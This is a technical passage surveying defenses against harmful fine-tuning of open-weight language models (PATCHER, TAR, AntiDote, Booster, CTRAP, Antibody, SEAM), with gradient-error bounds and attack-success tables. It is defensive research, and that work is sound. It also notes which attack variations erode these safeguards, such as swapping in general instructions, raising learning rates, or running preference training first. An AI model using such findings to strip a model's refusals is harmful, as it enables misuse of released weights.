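MUDMAN's results also complicate both explanations for the failure of negated cross-entropy in TAR. Negated cross-entropy worked best in the experiments that measured how much the attacker's loss recovered, even with first-order gradients, while entropy worked best on WMDP. So neither the loss nor the estimator always causes failure. Rescaling the gradient may have prevented the growth that Deng and colleagues describe, and masking limited which weights could change. Sondej and colleagues attacked their models for at most 300 forward and backward passes, so the result doesn't show that negated cross-entropy would resist a longer attack.

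## Longer simulated attacks and reused attack shifts

TAR runs a new simulated attack before every update to θ, so doubling the length of the attack nearly doubles the compute needed for training. With 750 updates and 64 steps per attack, training already takes 48,000 attack steps. PATCHER (June 2026) makes longer attacks practical by reusing each one many times. The defender runs a long attack, saves the attack shift δ = θ_K − θ, and then trains for hundreds of steps to keep the model safe with that same shift added to its weights.

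### One attack, a thousand defense steps

In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, the defender minimizes

α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ),

where L_safe is the cross-entropy on safe answers to harmful prompts. The first term trains the attacked model to refuse, and the second trains the released model to refuse. There is no separate term for ordinary capability. Training alternates between two stages:

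1. Copy θ, fine-tune the copy on harmful data for K steps, and save the shift δ.
2. Take k defense steps on the loss above, holding δ constant, and then return to stage 1 with the new weights.

At the first defense step after an attack, the gradient of L_safe(θ + δ) equals the first-order estimate. By the second step, θ has changed but δ has not, so θ + δ is no longer the point that a fresh attack would reach.

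The main experiments ran 15 rounds, each with K = 300 attack steps and k = 1,000 defense steps, for a total of 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defense steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack before every defense step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps.

Those experiments also set α to 0.5. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 steadily lowered the success of later attacks, but at α = 1 the model sometimes gave incoherent answers. With α well above 0.5, the model's loss on safe answers became much lower with the shift than without it, so the defender had tuned the model to work with a shift that the released weights would not include.

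### Which part of the error a longer attack reduces

Proposition 1 bounds the relative error of the first-order estimate, measured against the exact meta-gradient of the real attack:

relative error ≤ (1 − ηM₋)^(−T) · (1 − ηM₊G)^(K − T) − 1.

The symbols are:

- K and T are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks (T_train and T_test in the original), with K no greater than T.
- η is the learning rate, which both attacks share.
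- M₋ is an upper limit on the size of the attack loss's curvature, written β in earlier sections.
- M₊ is the same limit for the defense loss.
- G limits the ratio between the two gradients. At every step from K to T, the attack gradient is at most G times as long as the defense gradient.

The proposition also requires ηM₋ and ηM₊G to be below 1 and assumes that both attacks use plain gradient descent on the same data.

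The proof compares three vectors: the estimate ∇L_def(θ_K), the gradient ∇L_def(θ_T) at the end of the real attack, and the exact meta-gradient. The second and third differ only by the attack Jacobian. Each factor of the Jacobian multiplies a vector's length by at least 1 − ηM₋, so undoing all T factors multiplies it by at most (1 − ηM₋)^(−T). Dropping the Jacobian therefore introduces an error of at most (1 − ηM₋)^(−T) − 1.

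The first and second vectors differ because the attack keeps changing the weights between steps K and T. Each of those steps has length η times the norm of the attack gradient, and M₊ limits how much the defense gradient can change over that distance. Adding up the T − K steps gives the factor that contains K.

For a small learning rate, the bound is approximately

ηM₋T + ηM₊G(T − K).

A longer simulation shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first, which depends on how long the attacker chooses to run the real attack.

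Setting K = T removes the mismatch and leaves a bound of (1 − ηM₋)^(−T) − 1. The bound reaches 1 after about 693 steps if ηM₋ is 0.001, and after about 69 if ηM₋ is 0.01. Past these lengths, it no longer guarantees that the estimate is better than an estimate of zero, which has a relative error of exactly 1 and would leave the weights unchanged. For the 2,000-step attacks in PATCHER's experiments, the bound stays below 1 only if ηM₋ is below about 0.00035.

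This is a worst case. In the three-direction example, ηM₋ is 0.5, so the bound on the relative error for a 20-step attack is about a million, while the actual error was 0.70. A defense loss that depended only on the steep first direction would reach the bound exactly. The true gradient would then be about a millionth of the estimate, but the two would still point the same way, so a huge relative error doesn't necessarily mean that training would fail.

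The bound can also get weaker as the defense gets better, because of the constant G. When a defense works well, the attacked model already gives safe answers, and the gradient of the defense loss at those weights is close to zero. The attack gradient may still be large, so G would have to be large too, which weakens the bound.

The experiments also used AdamW for both the attack and the defense. AdamW rescales gradients, so the learning rate of 0.00001 can't simply replace η in the formula. The proposition is best read as an argument for why the length of the simulated attack should matter, not as a calculation of the error in the trained models.

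### How long a shift stays useful

Proposition 2 covers reuse. It assumes that the simulated and real attacks have the same length T, and that the defender takes k steps of plain gradient descent with the shift held fixed. The relative error is then at most

(1 − ηM₋)^(−T) − 1 + η²M₋M₊Tk,

plus terms of order η³. The first part is the cost of dropping the Jacobian, as before, and reuse adds only the last term.

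That term is the product of two factors. The first is how far the defender's weights move, which is roughly proportional to ηk. The second is how much each unit of movement changes the true shift, which is at most (1 + ηM₋)^T − 1, or about ηM₋T. PATCHER's developers conclude that reuse does little harm within a limited window because its effect is second-order in the learning rate.

But T and k are large. Suppose ηM₋ and ηM₊ are both 0.001 and T is 300. The full bound, before the approximation for small η, is 0.35 with no reuse. It rises to 0.46 after 200 defense steps, 0.75 after 500 and 2.39 after 1,000. With these values, the "second-order" effect is small at 200 steps but is the largest part of the bound at 1,000.

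The ridge in the three-direction example shows how reusing an attack shift for too long can fail. Let the defense loss be ½z², so the defender wants the attacked model to end at z = 0. A 20-step attack from z = 1 ends at 2.65, a shift of 1.65. If the defender holds that shift fixed and trains to convergence, it moves to z = −1.65, where the shift would bring it to zero. But a fresh attack from there has a different shift and ends at −4.39, further from zero than before the defense. Repeated rounds do bring z to 0, the correct answer, if the defender recomputes the shift each time before moving about three-quarters of the way to the point that would cancel it.

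The measured effect of reusing attack shifts follows a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts in each of three test sets that the attacked model answered in full.

| Defense steps per shift | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Reusing each attack shift for 500 steps instead of 200 made little difference, but reusing it for 1,000 made the defense clearly worse. Staleness may not be the only reason, because a shorter window also means more attacks over the same number of defense steps. A 15,000-step run would use 75 different shifts at k = 200 but only 15 at k = 1,000, and the extra variety could itself improve resistance.

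In *Large-Scale Meta-Learning with Continual Trajectory Shifting*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2021) had already used a related shortcut to find starting weights suited to training runs of 1,000 steps. After each change to the starting weights, they shifted the partly trained weights by the same amount and continued the inner run instead of restarting it. Like PATCHER, their method assumes that shifting the starting weights shifts the resulting weights by the same amount.

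Shin and colleagues showed that the accumulated error grows with the square of the number of inner steps. In their measurements, errors rose sharply with run length and both learning rates. The method still beat earlier first-order methods on image classification, but the advantage disappeared when they left out the correction or moved the weights the same distance in a random direction.

That explanation doesn't apply to PATCHER, which uses a full-length shift from the first defense step. The explanation depends on inner runs that start short and get longer, so that the early updates are accurate and steer the search away from poor solutions before the error builds up.

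A parallel version of PATCHER adds a second kind of staleness. One process attacks continuously while another defends, so the defender receives attacked weights that started from an older copy of the model. It computes δ by subtracting its own current weights from those attacked weights. δ is therefore the shift caused by the attack minus all the defense updates made since the attacker copied the model, a case Proposition 2 doesn't cover.

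The parallel version was less resistant than the sequential one, slightly on AdvBench and more so on BeaverTails. After the standard attack, its success rate was 19.0% on AdvBench and 26.1% on BeaverTails, compared with 18.2% and 18.1% for the sequential version. The parallel version cut training time from 2.25 hours to 1.55 but roughly doubled total memory, from 44 GB to 91 GB.

### Results against 2,000-step attacks

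PATCHER's main tests used the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, first trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. After each defense was applied, the attack fine-tuned all of the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success for the attacker.

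| Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Ordinary safety tuning used the same safe answers for 15,000 steps but no simulated attack, so it is the fairest comparison. Compared with it, PATCHER cut the attacker's success rate by half to two-thirds. The methods ranked in the same order on larger models, but attacks succeeded more often. On AdvBench, PATCHER lowered the success rate from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama-3-8B.

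The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. When four other language models rescored the answers from the main attack, PATCHER still ranked first. Averaged over the three prompt sets, they marked 14% to 22% of answers as harmful with ordinary safety tuning and 10% to 17% with PATCHER. That is a reduction of about a quarter, compared with nearly 60% when Qwen3-Max was the judge. A student who labeled a sample of answers by hand agreed with only 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" labels.

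PATCHER's developers varied the number of simulated steps, K. Protection was weak at 50 steps and improved quickly up to 300, after which the gains shrank. The bound in Proposition 1 also improves with longer simulations, but its improvement is not concentrated in the first 300 steps. Against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps removes only 13% of the missing steps. If ηM₋ and ηM₊G are both 0.0002, for instance, the bound falls from 1.20 at 50 steps to 1.10 at 300 and 0.49 at 2,000.

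They suggest that the gains shrink because the simulated and real attacks use different data, so their paths separate as both get longer. Another possible explanation is that the 300-step simulation is already three-quarters as long as the real attack, measured by the number of harmful examples processed. Only a fifth of the real attack's examples are harmful, so at a batch size of 4 it processes about 1,600 of them, counting repeats. The simulated attack uses only harmful data and processes 1,200 examples in 300 steps.

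Simulating more steps also makes the shift larger, so some of the improvement may come from training against bigger changes to the weights, whether or not the estimate gets closer to the true gradient. Scaling the shift from a 50-step attack to the size of the shift from a 300-step attack would separate the two effects.

The training records give some evidence that the protection isn't specific to the stored shifts. Each round's attack draws new harmful examples, yet the loss on safe answers rose more slowly under attack in later rounds. The loss on harmful answers also stayed higher than with ordinary safety tuning, although PATCHER's objective doesn't include that loss. So the defense seems to slow the attacker somewhat, as well as making the model tolerate the shift.

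### Was the comparison with TAR fair?

TAR's 91.2% is far worse than the result of ordinary safety tuning, which suggests a problem with the TAR baseline. PATCHER's developers used TAR's official code and gave it a similar amount of training time (2.50 hours, against 2.25 for PATCHER), but the setup was unfavorable to TAR in other respects.

Tamirisa and colleagues designed their refusal recipe for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, and used TAR to make those refusals last. Here TAR started from a model that had never learned to refuse, so it had to both teach refusal and protect it in 250 updates. Ordinary safety tuning had 15,000 updates, although each TAR update averages gradients from 16 points along an attack.

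The comparison also set the weight on the defense loss to 4.0, the value Tamirisa and colleagues used for removing knowledge of biology, rather than the 0.1 they used for refusals. PATCHER's developers tried several settings for two other baselines but report a single configuration for TAR.

The Llama-3-8B test is more informative because TAR ran out of memory, so the comparison used its officially released model. That model did better than ordinary safety tuning on AdvBench (80.8% against 90.7%) and HEx-PHI (76.2% against 91.3%), but worse on BeaverTails. PATCHER did better than the TAR model on all three. Even this result provides little evidence about gradient estimates, since both methods use first-order estimates and differ in their losses, attack lengths, training data and number of updates.

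### When the attacker changes the recipe

PATCHER's advantage shrank when the real attack used different data from the simulated one. When the harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 37.1%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary safety tuning. When they came from Toxic-DPO, the rates on AdvBench were 71.4% and 76.1%.

Other changes had similar effects. The next table averages success over the three prompt sets.

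| Attack | Ordinary safety tuning | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| General instructions in place of math problems | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Preference training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.1% |

The second row is the most surprising because the attacker kept the same kind of harmful data and changed only the harmless 80% of the mixture, yet PATCHER's lead fell from 30 points to 6. The PATCHER paper suggests that general instruction data resembles the harmful data more closely than math problems do, and so interferes more with the learned refusals.

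In the last row, the attacker first trained the model to prefer harmful answers over its own refusals. This directly lowered the probability of safe answers, which the simulated attacks never did. PATCHER ended slightly worse than ordinary safety tuning.

Proposition 1 covers only a mismatch in attack length, so it doesn't apply to most of these rows. It does include the learning rate, but a higher one increases both parts of the error. The proposed remedy is to vary the learning rates, optimizers and losses of the simulated attacks, as TAR does with its set of attackers.

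### Letting a network generate the attack

A defender can also avoid simulated fine-tuning altogether. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the harmful weight change in a single pass. For each harmful prompt, the hypernetwork takes the defended model's internal activations and outputs a low-rank patch to add to the model's weights.

Training alternates between the two networks. While the defended model is frozen, the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer harmful answers to safe ones. The hypernetwork is then frozen, and the defended model learns to prefer the safe answers even with the patch applied. These updates change only the defended model's own low-rank adapter, and its capability loss is computed with the patch removed.

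Write P(θ) for the patch, which depends on θ through the activations. The attacked weights are θ + P(θ), and the defender's gradient is

∇L_def(θ + P(θ)) + J_Pᵀ ∇L_def(θ + P(θ)),

where J_P is the Jacobian of the patch with respect to θ. The first term goes straight to the defended weights and treats the patch as a fixed shift, just as PATCHER does. The second runs back through the patch, the hypernetwork and the activations to θ. Freezing the hypernetwork stops its own weights from changing but doesn't block this route. If the defender's code treats the activations as constants, however, the second term vanishes and only the fixed-shift gradient remains.

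Ordinary fine-tuning is differentiable, although Sanyal and colleagues say it isn't. MLAC trains through 16 attack steps, and the obstacle to doing this with larger models is the compute and memory it takes. Sanyal and colleagues also describe AntiDote as having end-to-end gradient flow without biased approximations. Its gradient can be exact, but only for the hypernetwork's attack. In a fine-tuning attack, the second term would contain the curvature of the attack loss at every step. In AntiDote, that term instead contains J_P, which describes how the trained hypernetwork responds to activations, and nothing in the training makes the two versions of the term agree.

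The second term may also be small. The hypernetwork and the defender use the same loss with opposite signs, so if the hypernetwork found the most damaging patch for every prompt, the term would be zero, as in conventional adversarial training.

AntiDote avoids estimator error, but the attack it trains against differs from real fine-tuning. Its patches are low-rank and differ from prompt to prompt, while a fine-tuning attacker makes one change, possibly to every weight, and uses it for all prompts. The survey by Zloczower and colleagues reflects this in-between position, listing AntiDote in its table among defenses against bounded perturbations but describing it in the text as simulating a future attacker.

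Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on a mixture that was 20% harmful. After this attack, 5.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were unsafe with AntiDote, compared with 38.1% after ordinary safety tuning and 28.5% with TAR. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 9.8%, 44.2% and 33.0%. Booster, which simulates a single attack step, came much closer to AntiDote, at 8.8% and 13.5% on the two models, and did slightly better than AntiDote on one of the ten models. Booster therefore achieved most of the measured reduction in unsafe answers without a hypernetwork or a long simulation.

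## One-step attacks and finite-difference curvature

A defender who simulates only one attack step has just one Jacobian factor, and for some losses can drop it with almost no effect on the gradient's accuracy. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains models so that a single harmful step lowers the attack loss as little as possible. The method uses no second derivatives, but its gradient is accurate as long as the step is short.

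### Booster's penalty and its gradient

Write a for the attack gradient ∇L_att(θ) and ā = a/‖a‖ for the vector of length 1 in the same direction. To the usual safety-training loss, Booster adds λ times the penalty

R(θ) = L_att(θ) − L_att(θ − αā).

This is how much one harmful step lowers the attack loss. The simulated attacker always moves a distance α, whatever the length of its gradient.

Let a and a′ be the attack gradients before and after the step, and let J be the Jacobian of the step. The exact gradient of the penalty is a − Jᵀa′. Booster replaces J with the identity matrix and uses a − a′. Huang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that J contains the Hessian, which takes a lot of computation, and that Finn and colleagues had already made a similar approximation in meta-learning.

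A Taylor expansion shows that the approximation is also accurate. Since a′ ≈ a − αHā, Booster's gradient is

a − a′ ≈ αHā = αHa/‖a‖.

The penalty is about α‖a‖, because a short step straight downhill lowers the loss by its length times the slope. The gradient of ‖a‖ is Ha/‖a‖, so the exact gradient of the penalty is also αHa/‖a‖ to leading order.

The Jacobian drops out because of the normalization. If θ moves by a small δ, then a changes by Hδ, but ā can only turn, since its length is fixed at 1. Its change is therefore perpendicular to ā, and the Jacobian of the step is

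J = I − (α/‖a‖)(I − āāᵀ)H.

Booster omits the term (α/‖a‖)H(I − āāᵀ)a′. The matrix I − āāᵀ removes the component along ā, and after a short step a′ still points almost entirely in that direction. Only part of the difference between a′ and a remains, so the omitted term is of order α². If no curvature exceeds β in size, the error is at most αβ/‖a‖ times the length of Booster's gradient. In the three-direction example, starting from (1, 1, 1) with α = 0.1, the relative error is about 0.2%.

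Without normalization, the shortcut would keep only half of the curvature term, as first-order MAML does. That half would still have the right direction, so a defender could correct the estimate by doubling λ.

The error bound grows as the defense succeeds, because a smaller ‖a‖ makes αβ/‖a‖ larger. A defender worried about this could compute the omitted term with a single Hessian-vector product.

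Subtracting the two losses also makes training more stable. Huang and colleagues first tried to maximize the attack loss after the step, but the loss exploded until the model repeated a single word. The gradient of that objective is about −a + αHā, and −a is much larger than the curvature term when the step is short. Booster's subtraction cancels −a and leaves only the curvature term. Over 10,000 training steps, ordinary safety training raised the loss on harmful answers from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. The Booster model therefore starts an attack with a lower harmful loss than the model with ordinary safety training, but its loss then falls more slowly.

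### What a single step leaves out

A nearly exact gradient for one step can still be a poor guide to a long attack. For the earlier three-direction example, the table gives the exact gradient of the total fall in attack loss, using plain attack steps at η = 0.1 from (1, 1, 1).

| Attack steps | Gradient of the fall in attack loss | Cosine with the one-step gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.75, 0.002, 0.051) | 1 |
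| 20 | (5.00, 0.033, 3.02) | 0.86 |
| 64 | (5.00, 0.072, 257) | 0.03 |

Nearly all of the attacker's progress in one step comes from the steep first direction, so the defender concentrates on that direction. The attacker gains speed along the ridge only in later steps, so a one-step penalty gives the ridge almost no weight. This limit comes from the mismatch between the one-step simulated attack and the longer real one. Restoring the dropped Jacobian would not help, because the gradients in the table are already exact.

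### Booster's results in 2024

Huang and colleagues designed Booster for fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads data and the provider runs the training. In their main attack, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples. Most examples came from a sentiment-classification task, and up to 20% were harmful. A classifier then judged the model's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts.

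Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, including zero, the share of harmful answers was 10.9% with Booster and 33.6% with ordinary safety training. At the highest proportion, the shares were 25.5% and 61.7%. Accuracy on the customer's task was slightly higher with Booster. Booster helped much less when the customer's data came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and training lasted 100 epochs. In that case, 36.7% of answers were harmful with Booster, compared with 40.7% with ordinary safety training.

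Each update needs three gradients: one on safe answers and two on the same batch of harmful ones, before and after the simulated step. Using the same batch keeps sampling noise from dominating the difference between the two harmful gradients. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used about 8.5 GB more memory. Fifty harmful examples were enough for the simulation. After the attack, 5.1% of answers were harmful, compared with 54% when the simulation used twenty.

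Results depended heavily on α. Harmful answers fell from 31.8% with no simulated step to 4.7% at α = 0.01 and 8.3% at α = 0.1, but steps of length 1 or more gave over 70%, worse than no defense. The penalty's weight could explain part of this, since Booster's gradient is roughly λαHā and grows with α. It doesn't explain all of it, because the defended model gave only 23.4% harmful answers with λ = 50 and α = 0.1, where the product λα is the same as with λ = 5 and α = 1. One possible explanation is that a long step can overshoot and raise the attack loss. The defender can then keep lowering the penalty by raising the loss at the shifted weights, without making real attacks any harder.

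### Combining weight and activation perturbations

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu et al., 2026) combines Booster with an earlier defense called Vaccine. Vaccine shifts the outputs of the model's attention layers in the direction that most increases the loss on safe answers, then trains the model to refuse despite the shift. The hybrid, VaccineBooster, adds the resulting gradient to λ(a − a′), so it estimates curvature the same way Booster does. Each update takes about four forward and backward passes.

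They fine-tuned each defended Llama-2-7B model for one epoch on 500 harmful examples, then tested it on ten harmful prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answers, and lower scores meant safer content.

| Defense | Moderation score after attack | Refusals after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |

Akram and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals, but say the evidence can't establish it. Each refusal changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points, and two runs of the same VaccineBooster configuration refused 20% and 40% of prompts. The evaluation also had no undefended model for comparison.

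The experiment provides even less evidence about the gradient difference, because it set λ to 0.001. Huang and colleagues used 5 with the same step length of 0.1, so their curvature term had 5,000 times the weight. Unless the harmful gradients were far larger than the safety gradient, the "Booster only" model was close to one with ordinary safety training. Raising λ to 0.1 in the hybrid improved the moderation score to 0.283, but this λ is still a fiftieth of Booster's original value.

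### Other losses after one step

Booster's gradient is accurate because the penalty measures the same loss the attacker lowers. If the defender measures a different loss after the step, that loss's gradient d generally has a large component perpendicular to ā. The omitted term is then about (α/‖a‖)H(I − āāᵀ)d, which is of the same order, α, as the curvature information the estimate keeps.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a different loss of this kind in *CTRAP*. Their defense takes one unnormalized harmful step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with the word "error" repeated. An attacker who keeps training on harmful data should end up with a useless model. They count three gradient evaluations per update, which matches the first-order estimate; the exact gradient would also need a Hessian-vector product.

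The trap works best when learning harmful answers also makes the model collapse. With a first-order estimate, the defender can encourage this only by changing the gradient of the collapse loss, not the attacker's gradient. CTRAP also doesn't subtract the collapse loss measured before the attack step, so part of its gradient pushes the released model toward collapse. The safety-training loss has to counteract that push.

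In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an average of 4.0% of answers were harmful after attack with CTRAP, compared with 25.1% with ordinary safety training. Against the largest attack on Gemma2-9B, which used 500 harmful examples, the figures were 11.3% and 65.5%. Like Booster, CTRAP was sensitive to step size. With 100 harmful examples, 2.2% of answers were harmful at a step size of 0.1, but 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1. It is puzzling that Yi and colleagues say the collapse loss rises as the trap activates, because by their definition a collapsed model has a low collapse loss. Their sample output does show the model repeating "error", as intended.

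Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, derive Booster's penalty from the goal of placing the released weights in a flat region of the attack loss. They measure sharpness as the largest fall in attack loss within a fixed distance of θ. If the defender found the lowest point exactly, and it was unique, Danskin's theorem would justify treating the shift from θ to that point as constant when differentiating. Antibody approximates the lowest point with one normalized step, which gives Booster's gradient difference. The main change from Booster is that the penalty's weight λ varies. It is zero when the safety gradient already reduces sharpness enough, and otherwise just large enough to guarantee a set reduction.

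Antibody also trains the model to refuse at the shifted weights, without backpropagating through the shift. Here the loss does differ from the attacker's, so the larger error applies. Nguyen and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured harmful answers after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on math problems with 20% harmful data:

| Components | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% |
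| Sharpness penalty | 13.0% |
| Sharpness penalty and reweighting during fine-tuning | 4.4% |
| Sharpness penalty, reweighting and refusal loss | 1.2% |

The reweighting reduces the influence of examples that the model is more likely to refuse than answer. It requires control over the later fine-tuning, which the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have. Of these results, only the 13.0% comes from a defense that a developer could build entirely into the released weights.

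### Finite differences in general

Booster's subtraction is an example of a finite difference, a standard way to measure curvature using gradients alone. For any vector v and small number ε,

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε.

If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is at most ½εM‖v‖². Using the gradients at θ + εv and θ − εv instead makes the error proportional to ε² on a smooth loss, but takes an extra gradient evaluation if the defender already has the gradient at θ.

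Fallah and colleagues applied this idea to meta-learning in Hessian-free MAML (HF-MAML). It needs no second derivatives, and the computation per update grows only linearly with the number of weights. Unlike first-order MAML, it can make the true meta-gradient as small as desired, given enough samples.

A defender could make the same substitution at every step of a long attack, replacing each H_k v_{k+1} in the backward pass with a difference of two gradients. This would save the memory needed to differentiate through a gradient calculation. The defender would still have to store or recompute every θ_k, and the error from each step would be multiplied by all the remaining factors.

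In exact arithmetic, a smaller ε gives a smaller error bound, but a computer rounds both gradients before subtracting them, and dividing by ε magnifies the rounding error. If each gradient has a rounding error of size r and v has length 1, the total error is at most about ½εM + 2r/ε. This bound is smallest at ε = 2√(r/M).

Rounding can also erase the shift itself. A shift of length 0.001 spread evenly over 7 billion weights moves each one by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so the weight moves by about six gaps. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the gap is about 0.0001, so the shift would disappear. Real shifts are uneven, so some weights would still move.

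### SEAM's opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use finite differences to train a trap called SEAM. Write b for the gradient of the loss on ordinary, benign tasks, b̄ for the same vector scaled to length 1, and s for the cosine between the harmful and benign gradients:

s = ā · b̄.

SEAM pushes s toward −1, so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. A harmful update then raises the benign loss and damages the model's general ability. A second loss term trains the model to refuse, and a third raises its loss on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues include the third term so that an attacker needs more steps, which gives the damage time to build up.

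The gradient of s follows from the same rule for normalized vectors as in Booster. With H_a and H_b for the Hessians of the harmful and benign losses,

∇s = H_a(b̄ − sā)/‖a‖ + H_b(ā − sb̄)/‖b‖.

SEAM replaces each Hessian-vector product with a finite difference:

∇s ≈ [∇L_att(θ + ε(b̄ − sā)) − a] / (ε‖a‖) + [∇L_ben(θ + ε(ā − sb̄)) − b] / (ε‖b‖),

where L_ben is the benign loss. This takes four gradients, two at θ and two at shifted weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

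(ε/2)(M_a/‖a‖ + M_b/‖b‖) + O(ε²),

where M_a and M_b limit how fast the two Hessians change near θ. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but they warn that too small an ε can make the subtraction numerically unstable. The problem may grow during training, because each shift has length ε√(1 − s²), which shrinks toward zero as s approaches −1.

To test the effect of ε, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with the cosine loss alone and attacked it at two learning rates. Values of 10⁻⁶, or of 10⁻² and above, either damaged the model before the attack or weakened its self-destruction afterwards. They chose 10⁻³. This is a rare test of how gradient accuracy affects a defense, since ε changes the estimate of ∇s but doesn't appear in the loss. They attribute the failures to inaccurate gradients, which fits the theory, but the ablation measured the models' performance and not the gradient error.

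The full SEAM method was effective against attacks of 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. Averaged over 20 runs at each of five learning rates, the harmfulness score stayed between 0% and 5.5%, compared with 47% to 80% for the undefended model. SEAM's average score on four general-ability tests fell from about 51% before the attack to 47.9% at the lowest learning rate and 26.6% at the highest. Without the cosine loss, attacks left general ability largely intact, so this loss causes the collapse. Adding the loss also roughly tripled the training time.

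### An attack of no length

SEAM's cosine loss doesn't simulate an attack, so Zloczower and colleagues class it separately from the look-ahead defenses. If an attacker moves a small distance t along −ā, the benign loss changes by about −t‖b‖s. The cosine gives the initial rate of damage, which is exact only as t goes to zero, because both gradients change after any real step.

The ε in SEAM's estimate doesn't lengthen the attack either, because the shift used to measure H_a points along b̄ − sā, which is perpendicular to the attacker's direction. In Booster, α is both the length of the simulated attack and the spacing of the finite difference, so changing it changes the attack the defender prepares for. Choosing a better ε in SEAM only makes the gradient for the same infinitesimal attack more accurate.

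An attack can eventually lower the benign loss even if the attack and benign gradients oppose each other at the start. For example, let the attack loss be ½(5x² + 0.1y²) and the benign loss −x + 2y, and run gradient descent on the attack loss from (1, 1) with η = 0.1. The initial cosine between the two gradients is −0.43, so the attack at first raises the benign loss. It quickly drives x toward zero, and after five steps the benign loss has risen by 0.87. But y keeps falling slowly, which lowers the benign loss. After 64 steps the net increase is only 0.05, and after 100 steps the benign loss is 0.27 lower than before the attack.

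The 250-step results show that SEAM's trap can keep working after the first step on a real model, at least when all of the attacker's data are harmful. An attacker can also mix in benign examples, whose gradients counteract the damage. When Wang and colleagues made 80% of the attack data benign, the SEAM model's general ability stayed at 50.8% instead of collapsing. Its harmfulness score still reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, which suggests that the refusal and harmful-loss terms provided most of the protection in this case.

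## Implicit differentiation through a converged attack

A defender who runs the simulated attack until it converges doesn't need to store its intermediate steps. The attack gradient is zero at a minimum of the attack loss, and that condition alone determines the endpoint. Implicit differentiation gives the shift in the endpoint needed to keep the attack gradient at zero when θ changes slightly.

The tool is the implicit function theorem. In this section, write φ for the weights where the attack ends, and suppose that φ and θ satisfy an equation F(φ, θ) = 0, with one component for each weight. If θ changes by a small δ, φ has to change by some ε that keeps F at zero:

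(∂F/∂φ) ε + (∂F/∂θ) δ = 0.

If the matrix ∂F/∂φ is invertible, exactly one ε satisfies this, and the Jacobian is

dφ/dθ = −(∂F/∂φ)⁻¹ (∂F/∂θ).

Square roots are a simple case. Differentiating φ² − θ = 0 gives dφ/dθ = 1/(2φ). At θ = 9, where φ = 3, a small increase in θ therefore raises φ by about a sixth as much, whatever method produced the root. The formula fails at φ = 0, where ∂F/∂φ is zero.

### Convergence erases the starting point

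For a converged fine-tuning attack, the condition is ∇L_att(φ) = 0. The starting weights θ don't appear in it, so ∂F/∂θ is zero. The other matrix, ∂F/∂φ, is the Hessian H of the attack loss at φ. If H is invertible, the attack Jacobian is zero, and so is the meta-gradient.

This zero is correct because an attack that converges to the same minimum from every starting point gives the same result after any small change to θ. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in few-shot learning, where the adapted weights depend less on the starting weights as the number of training steps grows.

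A large model's attack loss usually has many minima and flat directions, so H is singular and the theorem no longer applies. Vicol and colleagues show that many Jacobians then satisfy the optimality condition. In a fine-tuning attack, these include any matrix whose outputs lie entirely along flat directions. The zero matrix is one of them, and their usual rule of choosing the smallest solution would select it. But gradient descent on a quadratic loss leaves edits along flat directions unchanged, so its true Jacobian isn't zero. On a more complicated loss, the Jacobian depends on the path the attacker took, which the optimality condition doesn't describe.

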